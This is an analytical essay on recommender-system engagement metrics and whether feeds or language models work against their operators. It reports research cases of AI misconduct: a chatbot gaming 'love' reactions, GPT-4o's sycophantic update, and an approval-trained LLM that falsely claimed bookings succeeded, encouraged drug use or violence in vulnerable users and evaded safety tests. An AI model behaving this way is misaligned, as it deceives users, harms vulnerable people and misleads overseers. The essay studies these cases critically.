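Facebook's experiment with notifications shows how a company could keep using a bad metric without noticing. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Facebook began sending one group of users only the notifications it considered relevant. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the comparison group. The published summary does not give the size of either change. A company that judged the idea on two weeks of data would have rejected it, even though it eventually produced the increase in time spent that the company wanted.

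A likely explanation is that unnecessary notifications bring people back today but lead them to ignore or switch off later ones. Instagram found a related problem with click rates. Someone who opens the app every morning may well tap on a notification, but would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram stopped selecting notifications by predicted clicks and began selecting those that most affected whether people visited. It then sent far fewer notifications, and engagement did not fall. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* now lists a prediction of whether the user wants a notification alongside the chance that they will open the app.

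The same pattern appears in feeds. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which a random group of users got a ranking formula with fewer terms for quality. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for "adsfarm" pages made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

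YouTube had a similar experience when it began to demote the sensational, tabloid-style videos it had noticed on people's homepages in 2015. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. Goodrow, writing in 2021, mentions only an increase of 0.5% over two and a half months, not the initial drop.

Most of the 26 experts at the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper, who came from 15 platforms and four universities, thought these reversals were rare. Netflix reviewed 200 of its tests and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant gain had turned into a significant loss. The experts also suspected that published work exaggerates the problem, because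 reversals make better stories.

This seriously challenges the view that engagement metrics routinely fail the companies that use them. But the experts named some exceptions, including changes to the quality or relevance of content. Such changes are a small share of all tests but a large share of those that matter to critics of social media, since clickbait, misinformation and abuse are all problems of quality. Two months is also too short to detect a loss like the one in Facebook's experiment, which appeared after two years. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce, partly because companies tend to stop tests with very good or very bad early results.

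Ranking by engagement has served the companies well compared with showing posts in chronological order. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, users who switched to a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the following three months. A group that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users with chronological feeds were also less likely to keep coming back, even after months or years. These comparisons slightly overstate the benefit of ranking by engagement, because the companies' normal feeds also rank partly by quality. But they support the premise that ranking raised what the companies wanted it to raise, and they cover a much longer period than a typical test.

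Engagement is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to a platform's commercial interests. Most platforms give quality a substantial weight in their formulas, even though many participants in the 2024 workshop had found that high-quality posts tended to have lower predicted engagement. Participants generally believed that quality improves retention in the long run. They also acknowledged other motives for weighting quality, such as satisfying advertisers and regulators or thinking it was the right thing to do.

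### Asking users what they want

Clicks and hours are imperfect measures, but satisfaction is hard to measure directly. Facebook's 2018 change to its feed was one of the largest in its history, yet a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had it and those who did not. One internal document described such measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Companies have had more success asking users about individual posts, because a model can learn to predict the answers.

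In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using these answers in ranking made people more likely to return, although several platforms had found links between the two. Companies have since published more results. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules classed a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%.

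Meta tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure. Facebook had been ranking posts for well over a decade by then, so the company had apparently missed out on a good deal of engagement by relying on users' behaviour instead of surveying them.

Other platforms report similar gains. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that training on questionnaire answers improved watch time and seven-day retention as well as satisfaction in a test on 5.1% of a video platform's traffic. Pinterest ranked posts partly by whether users would return to ones they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited posts rose by 0.95% to 1.42% in a two-month test with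 about 12 million users in each group. Since Pinterest had trained the model to increase revisits, this is weaker evidence about whether people valued the app more overall.

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and other researchers at Meta asked users in 18 countries whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to return to see more like it. Each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. The researchers' model correctly predicted whether a user would come back the next day 78% of the time without survey answers and 83% of the time with the answer about returning. The other two questions made no significant difference.

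When the platform changed its ranking formula to include predicted answers about returning, visits per user rose by a barely detectable 0.03 percentage points over 14 days, and reported content fell by 1.36 points. Users and the company both gained something. But asking whether a video was worth their time, the question closest to what users might want from a feed, did little to help predict what the company wanted. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only short-term behaviour, and people might eventually leave an app full of videos that were not worth watching. If they do not, a company could close its firm-metric gap completely and still show users videos that waste their time.

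Meta also still measures success by engagement. Its *2026* (2026), a post about how AI was helping its business, reports that ranking improvements in the last quarter of 2025 increased views of Facebook posts and videos by 7%, and that time spent on video was growing by double digits in the United States.

### When the metric suits the team

A metric that harms a company can still benefit its employees. Bergen and Shaw report that YouTube uses its main metrics to decide both how to pay staff and how to build its recommendation system. Holmström and Milgrom's example therefore applies to both the software and the employees who adjust it.

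An expert at the 2026 workshop described how a team might exploit this. Suppose past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60. A team whose target is activity on day 7 could send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would probably stop predicting activity on day 60, because the people in the earlier experiments returned because they liked the app, not because they got a notification. The team would meet its target, but the company would gain little or nothing.

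In that case the software follows the team's instructions, and the employees fail the firm by pursuing whatever earns them bonuses, as in Kerr's example of universities. This weakens the claim that feeds gave companies what they wanted. It also weakens the claim that AI was responsible, because the same team could have done the same thing with a mailing list.

Companies can make such behaviour harder by keeping comparison groups for longer. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", and they know of at least seven platforms that run some single-feature tests for three months or more. But long tests are expensive to maintain, and they require a company to withhold what may be a better product from some of its users. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's results has little reason to fund a test that won't produce evidence until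 next year.

### How quickly companies corrected their metrics

Supporters of the operator reading can accept all these cases and reply that the failures were temporary. They can argue that companies corrected a metric when it hurt their own business and were much slower to do so when it hurt only outsiders, so the companies were willing to tolerate the harm that persisted.

YouTube's history fits this fairly well. The company changed its main metric within about a year of learning that clicks were misleading, even though the change reduced views by a fifth. But it did not begin to demote "borderline" videos, such as conspiracy theories that come close to breaking its rules, until 2019. The time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to then fell by 70%, so the company was evidently able to reduce this viewing once it decided to.

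But conspiracy theories were harder to detect than misleading videos. YouTube could see from its own records that people were abandoning misleading videos after a few seconds, while identifying a conspiracy theory required human evaluators, written guidelines and a model trained on the evaluators' judgements. That work may explain some of the delay. The company had also been keeping racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011.

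Goodrow also argues that borderline videos lose YouTube money, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. If he is right, YouTube took until 2019 to correct a problem that hurt its own interests. Facebook was similarly slow to change the weight on angry reactions. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company misjudged its own interests or was indifferent to the harm.

A more direct test is what a company does when a fix would reduce engagement. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes filters that remove out-of-date posts from a feed. The engineers tuned them to have no effect on engagement. They ruled out stricter filters, which would have removed far more stale posts, because these would have left too few posts to choose from and reduced engagement. Over two months, the filters they chose lowered the rate at which users dismissed posts by 0.16%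 and raised positive engagement by 0.26%. Stale posts are a minor nuisance, and a stricter filter might have removed things people wanted to see. Zuckerberg set a similar limit on fixes for a more serious problem, the spread of false posts through long chains of reshares.

The reply is therefore right about the general direction, but only a handful of cases support it, and companies chose to publish most of the successful ones. Its division between insiders and outsiders is also too neat, because harm to outsiders can become a company's problem when someone who can withhold money objects to it. The advertisers' boycott cost YouTube money over offensive videos, although many of the people those videos insulted had presumably never watched them.

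## Whether any system worked against its operator's intent

YouTube's algorithm promoted misleading videos because the company had designed it to count views, and the company fixed the problem by counting something else. A system could also earn its reward in a way that nobody at the company had considered, and continue unnoticed. If a feed had done this, it would be evidence against the operator reading.

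A reasonable test for subversion is whether a system followed a strategy that its operator did not ask for, would have rejected, and did not detect at once. Facebook's heavy weighting of comments was not subversion, because the company chose it. It also would not be subversion if a ranker promoted old concert recordings because they proved unexpectedly popular, since the company would have approved. The detection condition excludes faults that engineers catch before launch. The test does not require anyone to decide whether the software was trying to do anything.

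The imaginary news app from the opening section, whose model promoted large photographs while reading time fell, meets all three conditions. Its failure falls in the metric-system gap, because the model missed the target its engineers gave it. A system can also meet the conditions while hitting its target, if it uses a method the company would have forbidden. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call this a specification problem, in which the designers state the end they want but not the acceptable means. This failure falls in the firm-metric gap, because the metric rewards something the company does not want. Russell's story of feeds that change their users' tastes is an example if the company would have objected.

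It is often hard to know whether a company would have objected to how its system increased engagement. A company that asks only for more return visits rules out very few ways of getting them.

### Rankers that look beyond the next click

Most rankers are trained only to predict immediate reactions, so their training does not account for the user's next visit. Anything such a ranker shows people may still change them, but its training does not reward it for changing them.

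Reinforcement learning brings later visits into the training. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, describe a version that they tested on YouTube, in which a model estimates the long-term value of each video. In simplified form:

long-term value = engagement now + γ × long-term value at the next visit

As before, γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a viewer would watch video A for 6 minutes and video B for 4. On the next visit, the viewer would watch for 5 minutes if they had seen A, or 9 if they had seen B. A ranker that counts only the present visit picks A. If γ is 0.9 and we ignore any further visits, A is worth 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5 minutes and B is worth 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 12.1, so a ranker trained on long-term value picks B.

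Video B might lead to more viewing because it introduced the viewer to a good channel, because it was the first part of a serial, or because it gave the viewer a new taste. The formula gives the same credit in each case, so training with it rewards a ranker for changing people's tastes whenever that increases viewing. But a rise in long-run engagement doesn't show that the ranker has changed anyone's tastes, because the other explanations would produce the same rise.

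### Experiments on simulated users

Krueger and colleagues tested whether setting γ to 0 removes the incentive, using a game in which a software agent plays each round against its own previous move. An agent that defects gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. An agent that learns only from the current round should therefore defect, and agents trained with a standard algorithm almost always did.

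The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its current reward. The outer loop had selected agents whose earlier moves left them in a better position. In a separate check without the outer loop, a different learning algorithm also produced cooperation in three of five runs, so a γ of 0 does not always prevent cooperation.

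Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service. Showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and people who liked the top article used the service more. The outer loop selected the recommenders that predicted clicks most accurately. With this loop, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also moved further and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers stress that they built the tendency to change into their simulated users, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify such a tendency but doesn't show that real readers have it.

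A company's A/B tests could similarly favour rankers that change people, although the experiment did not model such tests. As one remedy, the researchers kept moving the agents between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studied a recommender that did learn from later rewards. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. The paper assumed that articles from the opposing side would make a partisan user more partisan, an assumption that some research on social media supports.

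The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified the user's political side. It then showed a left-wing user mostly right-wing articles, which earned few clicks but strengthened the user's preference for left-wing ones. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles to collect the reward. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not shift centrists' preferences, because it could not increase its reward by doing so. The strategy also worked on types of user it had not been trained on.

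Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits this kind of tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. The definition separates manipulation that looks deliberate from accidental influence, but nobody can apply it directly to a live feed because that world does not exist.

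A much simpler policy got about as many clicks in the same simulation. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. It is also a little reassuring, because a company that discovered the problem could fix it and lose almost no clicks. On a real platform, the manipulative strategy's advantage might also be too small for a system to learn from.

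Russell himself helped create the most elaborate of these simulations, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). It represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users with preferences near certain directions made less random choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt preferences that the feed would satisfy. The researchers adapted this idea from an economic theory.

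The table compares three recommenders over ten rounds. The last two columns show how the same choices score under the preferences users had at the start and under those they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
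| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted recommender, but largely by changing what users liked. The short-sighted recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. A penalty for moving users away from the two reference points prevented most of the change. It also reduced engagement by 30% compared with unpenalised reinforcement learning, a loss Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Few companies would accept a loss near that size, though the figure would be different on a real platform.

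The researchers chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning's incentive to manipulate people would lead to manipulation. They acknowledge that not every real setting is like that, and they write that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". Their method for predicting changes in preferences is trained on records of what a feed showed people and what they chose, which platforms already have. But to try it before launching a new ranker, a company would also need a model of how preferences lead to choices, which the researchers expect to be hard to design in practice.

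A simulation can also make long-run training look beneficial. Ie and colleagues simulated documents of varying quality, with higher quality making sessions last longer. Recommenders that learned from long-term value chose better documents and produced more engagement than those that considered only short-term value. In these simulations, whether reinforcement learning manipulated people or served them well depended on what the researchers had assumed would bring people back.

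### Reinforcement learning on real platforms

Facebook has used reinforcement learning outside simulations. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that replaced an earlier model for certain push notifications. The old model predicted whether people would click on a notification and whether it would lead to a meaningful interaction. The new one estimates the long-term value of sending each notification and of dropping it, then sends it if the value of sending is higher by a large enough margin. The system is rewarded for activity and interactions on Facebook and penalized for each notification it sends. The engineers also adjusted the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to its previous level, so the system could not simply send more of them.

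The company reported significantly more activity and meaningful interactions but gave no figures. It compared the new system with the old model, not with a reinforcement learning system that ignored the future, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from considering the future. *Horizon* includes a tool for checking whether a problem is sequential. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if nothing the system knows about a user helps predict that user's next state, reinforcement learning adds nothing to ordinary prediction.

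YouTube's ranker considered only immediate engagement when Ie and colleagues tested an alternative on a small share of users for three weeks. The alternative used the same input data and basic model design but predicted long-term engagement instead. Its users spent more time engaged per session than the comparison group. In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described another YouTube recommender that used reinforcement learning. In live tests, its individual components each changed viewing time by less than 1%.

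The Chinese video app Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning on a core part of its feed. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system trained to shorten the time before a user reopens the app. Each time someone requests more videos, the system sets the weights on eight predicted reactions, such as likes, comments and watch time, and the usual formula uses those weights to rank the videos. People at the company therefore no longer choose the weights, though they did choose the system's goal.

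After about 100 days, people in the test group opened the app 0.45% more often than those in a group whose weights came from a conventional automatic search. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and Kuaishou fully launched the system. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a later system that learns the long-run value of connecting a viewer with a particular creator. In a late 2024 test on Kuaishou's short-video feed, the system increased average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

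Gauci et al., Ie et al. and Cai et al. measured activity, engagement and return visits, but did not report whether users' tastes had changed, whether users had become more predictable, or whether they were glad to have come back. A company could test whether a long-run ranker changes its users by giving it to one group and a different ranker to another for several months, then putting both groups on the same feed. If the group that had used the long-run ranker still chose differently from identical sets of posts, the ranker had probably changed them. The company would then need to distinguish new tastes from new knowledge, such as having learned about a channel.

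The published evidence contains no confirmed case of a feed manipulating its users to earn a later reward. The small gains at YouTube and Kuaishou don't suggest that either system had a powerful way to change people, though a small average could hide a large effect on a few. Even if Kuaishou's system did change people's tastes, it might not have worked against the company's intent. Kuaishou wanted users to return sooner, and nobody outside the company knows which methods it would have rejected.

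Rohin Shah and Ivan Vendrov disagreed about how closely recommender systems resemble the systems that worry AI safety researchers. Shah argued that alignment is about systems that act deliberately and make plans in unfamiliar situations, which recommenders do not do. Vendrov replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards a goal, and that they constantly face new situations because the world keeps changing. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. He thought most reinforcement learning systems were better understood as repeating what had worked before, with possible exceptions for the largest projects, such as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero.

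The published designs mostly support Shah's view that recommenders do not plan. Facebook's system chooses between sending and dropping a notification, and Kuaishou's sets eight numbers. But the simulated recommender that polarised its users did not need to plan. It learned its three-stage strategy by trial and error, and the strategy worked on unfamiliar types of user. So even if Shah is right, recommenders might still learn to manipulate people.

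Some companies have continued to use reinforcement learning since that exchange. The Chinese online retailer JD fully deployed a recommender trained this way in its homepage feed after a test in which both clicks and purchases rose, according to *GenRec* (2026). Netflix has taken a more cautious approach with a different system, also called GenRec, by giving more weight in training to viewing that past data associates with long-term satisfaction. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) explains that the model might otherwise recommend too much binge-watching or favor immediate clicks over retention. Netflix chose this method over full reinforcement learning because it is simpler, cheaper and more stable.

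*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes the clearest recent example of a system that raised an estimate of success without producing the success. Engineers trained a commercial recommender against a reward model, a second model that estimates how good each recommendation is. Some of the reward model's scores improved, but the main engagement metrics did not change significantly in a two-week live test. The engineers saw the problem in an ordinary A/B test and changed the training to rely less on unreliable scores, so this was not a case of subversion.

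### The flattering version of ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a better-documented case of a deployed system earning approval in a way its operator then rejected. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Users soon found that it praised absurd business ideas and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

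OpenAI explained in a post-mortem that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated evaluations looked good before the launch, and A/B tests suggested that users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation that measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it released the model.

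In November 2025 Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that daily return visits had also increased in the A/B tests. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. The company had therefore been warned about roughly the right problem, but the increase in return visits gave it a commercial reason to launch anyway.

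This comes closer to subversion than any documented case involving a feed. OpenAI had not asked for flattery, and it withdrew the model within days of seeing how it behaved in public. The condition about detection is harder to judge. Testers had noticed something before the launch, but the people who approved the update did not treat it as a reason to stop. OpenAI may have rejected the flattery only because users complained so loudly.

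The technology writer Jasmine Sun argued in May 2025, soon after the update, that the fault lay with OpenAI rather than the model. OpenAI is a product company as well as a research laboratory, and product companies test changes and launch the ones that users respond to. It could make the model less obsequious, and eventually did. In Sun's view, the conflict was between the company's safety aims and its product goals, and between what people say they want from AI and the replies they reward with a thumbs-up.

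Sun is right that people decided to launch the model and that the company's control over it was never really in doubt. But OpenAI says it did not foresee how the new reward signal would combine with its other changes. Thumbs-up ratings partly rewarded agreement, while the company wanted helpfulness, so the main failure was in the firm-metric gap. If OpenAI had learned what the model did and kept it for the extra visits, the public-firm gap would have been the better explanation.

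OpenAI reversed its mistake in three days, whereas Facebook took years to remove the extra weight on angry reactions. One likely reason is that a single flattering reply is easy to recognise and share. People can detect a feed's bias towards angry posts only by comparing thousands of posts, each of which may look ordinary.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a smaller failure, in a chatbot that researchers trained to earn more "love" reactions. Users often give these reactions at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot began to say goodbye more often. The share of its messages containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimised version, which sometimes said it turn after turn. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system earns reward in a way that defeats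 the reward's purpose. Nobody would have asked for this strategy, but it falls short of subversion because the researchers noticed it during testing.

### Language models trained to please an audience

Language models can also write the posts that compete for attention in a feed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who chose between pairs of posts. The models learned from the winning posts, and in one of the two versions of the training they also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new posts for disinformation.

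| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Posts with disinformation before | Posts with disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning posts | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, winning posts | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama, winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou report a 7.5% gain in engagement for Qwen, with 188.6% more disinformation. In absolute terms, the increase in disinformation was smaller, at about three posts in every hundred. Disinformation fell for Llama while its posts became more popular, so competition for attention does not always make a model less truthful. However, both models became more likely to encourage unsafe behaviour. El and Zou also simulated sales and election campaigns, and found some increase in harmful output in 18 of their 20 comparisons across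 all the tasks.

The abstract's figures for sales and elections pair gains and harms from different models or training methods, so they need more care. For example, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation reported with it comes from Qwen. El and Zou checked one sales result with real people, who preferred the trained model's text in 56.2% of cases. They did not report a similar check for social media posts.

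The experiment illustrates a different gap depending on who the operator is. A newspaper that wanted accurate posts but trained its model on popularity would have a gap between its intent and its metric. A propagandist who was happy to spread falsehoods would have got what they wanted, and the harm would come from the gap between the operator's aims and the public's interests.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found more elaborate strategies in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a safety-trained version of Llama, using approval from simulated users as the reward. In one task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked being told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, it learned to encourage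 users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because they rewarded its support.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training when every user rewarded them. Because that is unrealistic, the researchers repeated the experiment on therapy-style conversations with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. They were easier to identify in the simulation than they might be in real life, because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. A real platform would have to infer this from users' behaviour, though it may have years of data.

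The developer's usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety evaluations. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

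A developer that wanted to help its users would have a firm-metric gap here, because approval rewarded behaviour the developer would have forbidden. The strategy would probably also meet the condition about detection, because an A/B test that averaged satisfaction over all users would mostly reflect those who had received sensible advice, and the vulnerable 2% would have rated the model highly too.

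## Which market failures could explain the harm

A business usually does better by pleasing its customers. If feeds mostly did what companies intended, proponents of the operator reading have to explain why serving users well was not more profitable. Economists suggest that people may use an app for longer than they would choose on reflection, stay on it only because everyone else does, or enjoy posts that harm other people. Other writers blame company law or the reliance on advertising.

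### Scrolling for longer than one would choose

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two sets of preferences. The user's impulsive part reacts to the post on the screen, while the reflective part decides whether to open the app at all. The model treats the reflective preferences as what the user really wants. The platform mistakes impulsive use for those preferences, like a party host who sees a guest absent-mindedly finish a bowl of crisps and assumes the guest would like another.

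After each post there is a probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", that the impulsive part keeps the user scrolling automatically. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stop. Each post has an average value v to the reflective part until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. The user could have spent the time on something else worth W. An average session then has this length and net value:

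length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts the user wanted to see, and the second covers the scrolling after they had seen enough. The user stays away if the net value would be negative. The table applies the formulas to an invented case with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Posts on offer | p | q | Posts per session | Net value to the user |
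|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish the 14 posts worth 1 to the user from the 14 posts worth 7. If it keeps making posts more moreish, sessions grow longer until the user gets nothing from them, and one more small change makes the user quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the highest engagement gives the user zero net value. When moreish posts are also better, engagement is a good guide to the user's value up to a point, beyond which it becomes a bad one.

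The platform in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it harms them because it misreads their behaviour. On its own, the model therefore supports a diagnosis of a firm-metric gap rather than bad incentives. Incentives affect whether the platform tries to discover its mistake. A platform that cared about the last column would pay for surveys to find out which kind of session it was producing. Selling advertising against each post gives it less reason to do so, because it earns more from 15 posts than from 10.

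*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates how much overuse there is. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from that time, and this group cut 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still spending 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that part of their use had been habit.

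Other participants got a tool for setting themselves daily limits that they usually could not override on the spot. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they could simply decide to stop.

Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%.

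TikTok's own time limit, which reduced teenagers' use by a minute and a half, looks even weaker next to a researchers' tool that reduced adults' use by 22 minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the tool's effect, because the researchers also walked people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and they expect the tool alone would have done less.

Using the apps less improved well-being only modestly, by 0.09 standard deviations in the group that received payments, mainly because people could concentrate better. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. The experiment did not change the feeds, so it shows that people overuse these apps but not how much of the overuse comes from ranking. The spread of short videos since 2020 may have made the problem worse.

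### Staying because everyone else does

People with perfect self-control can still get stuck on a platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to respond to offers about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money depending on their answers. The researchers told students they would carry out a mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

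| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they needed to quit if the researchers had also asked the other participants to quit for money | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, themselves included, to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average student values TikTok at $55 by the usual measure, which compares having the app with being the only person without it. If the same student would be $24 better off with nobody on TikTok, being the only one without it must be about $79 worse than nobody having it. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they still used an app they wished did not exist, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

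A general dislike of phones or technology companies might have produced the same answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with maps apps, which students did not want to get rid of. A more serious limitation is that only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study, and people willing to give up TikTok for a month may be unusually tired of it. Participants in the Instagram study also put the chance of the mass deactivation at only about 45%, although those who thought it more likely were keener on it.

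People who are trapped in this way keep using a product even when it gives them a bad experience, which Zuckerberg said in his court defence that people would not do. Because they stay, a company can't protect them by replacing clicks with retention as its metric. A company can even gain by making life worse for people who leave. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone, which may increase iPhone sales by making it embarrassing not to own one.

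In most markets, a rival would attract unhappy customers. Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute argue that this rarely happens in social media because people join platforms that others already use and the existing competitors all depend on advertising. They point to designs that might serve users better, such as "bridging" systems, which recommend posts that people on different sides approve of. Platforms have used these systems to choose fact-checking notes, but not in their main feeds.

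TikTok is an obvious counterexample, since it broke into the market and forced YouTube and Instagram to copy it. Cooper and Arnao answer that TikTok found a more effective way to maximise engagement, which helped advertisers much more than users. This is fair, but it also counts against competition as a remedy, because new companies funded by advertising may compete harder for attention. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, found that competition between recommenders generally improved outcomes in a simulated society. The simulated users only played a cooperation game and changed partners, so the result is at most a reason to investigate further.

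### Costs that fall on other people

An insulting post about the other political party mostly harms people other than the user who enjoys it. Milli and colleagues measured how far Twitter's ranking favoured such posts. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order.

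The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the political opponents of the reader or the tweet's author (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political tweets less (0.18). The ranking of political tweets therefore seems to have served neither the readers nor the people the tweets attacked.

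The researchers built a feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A platform could therefore close the gap between its metric and its users' wishes and still harm other people. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, most of this problem went away, although they had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from.

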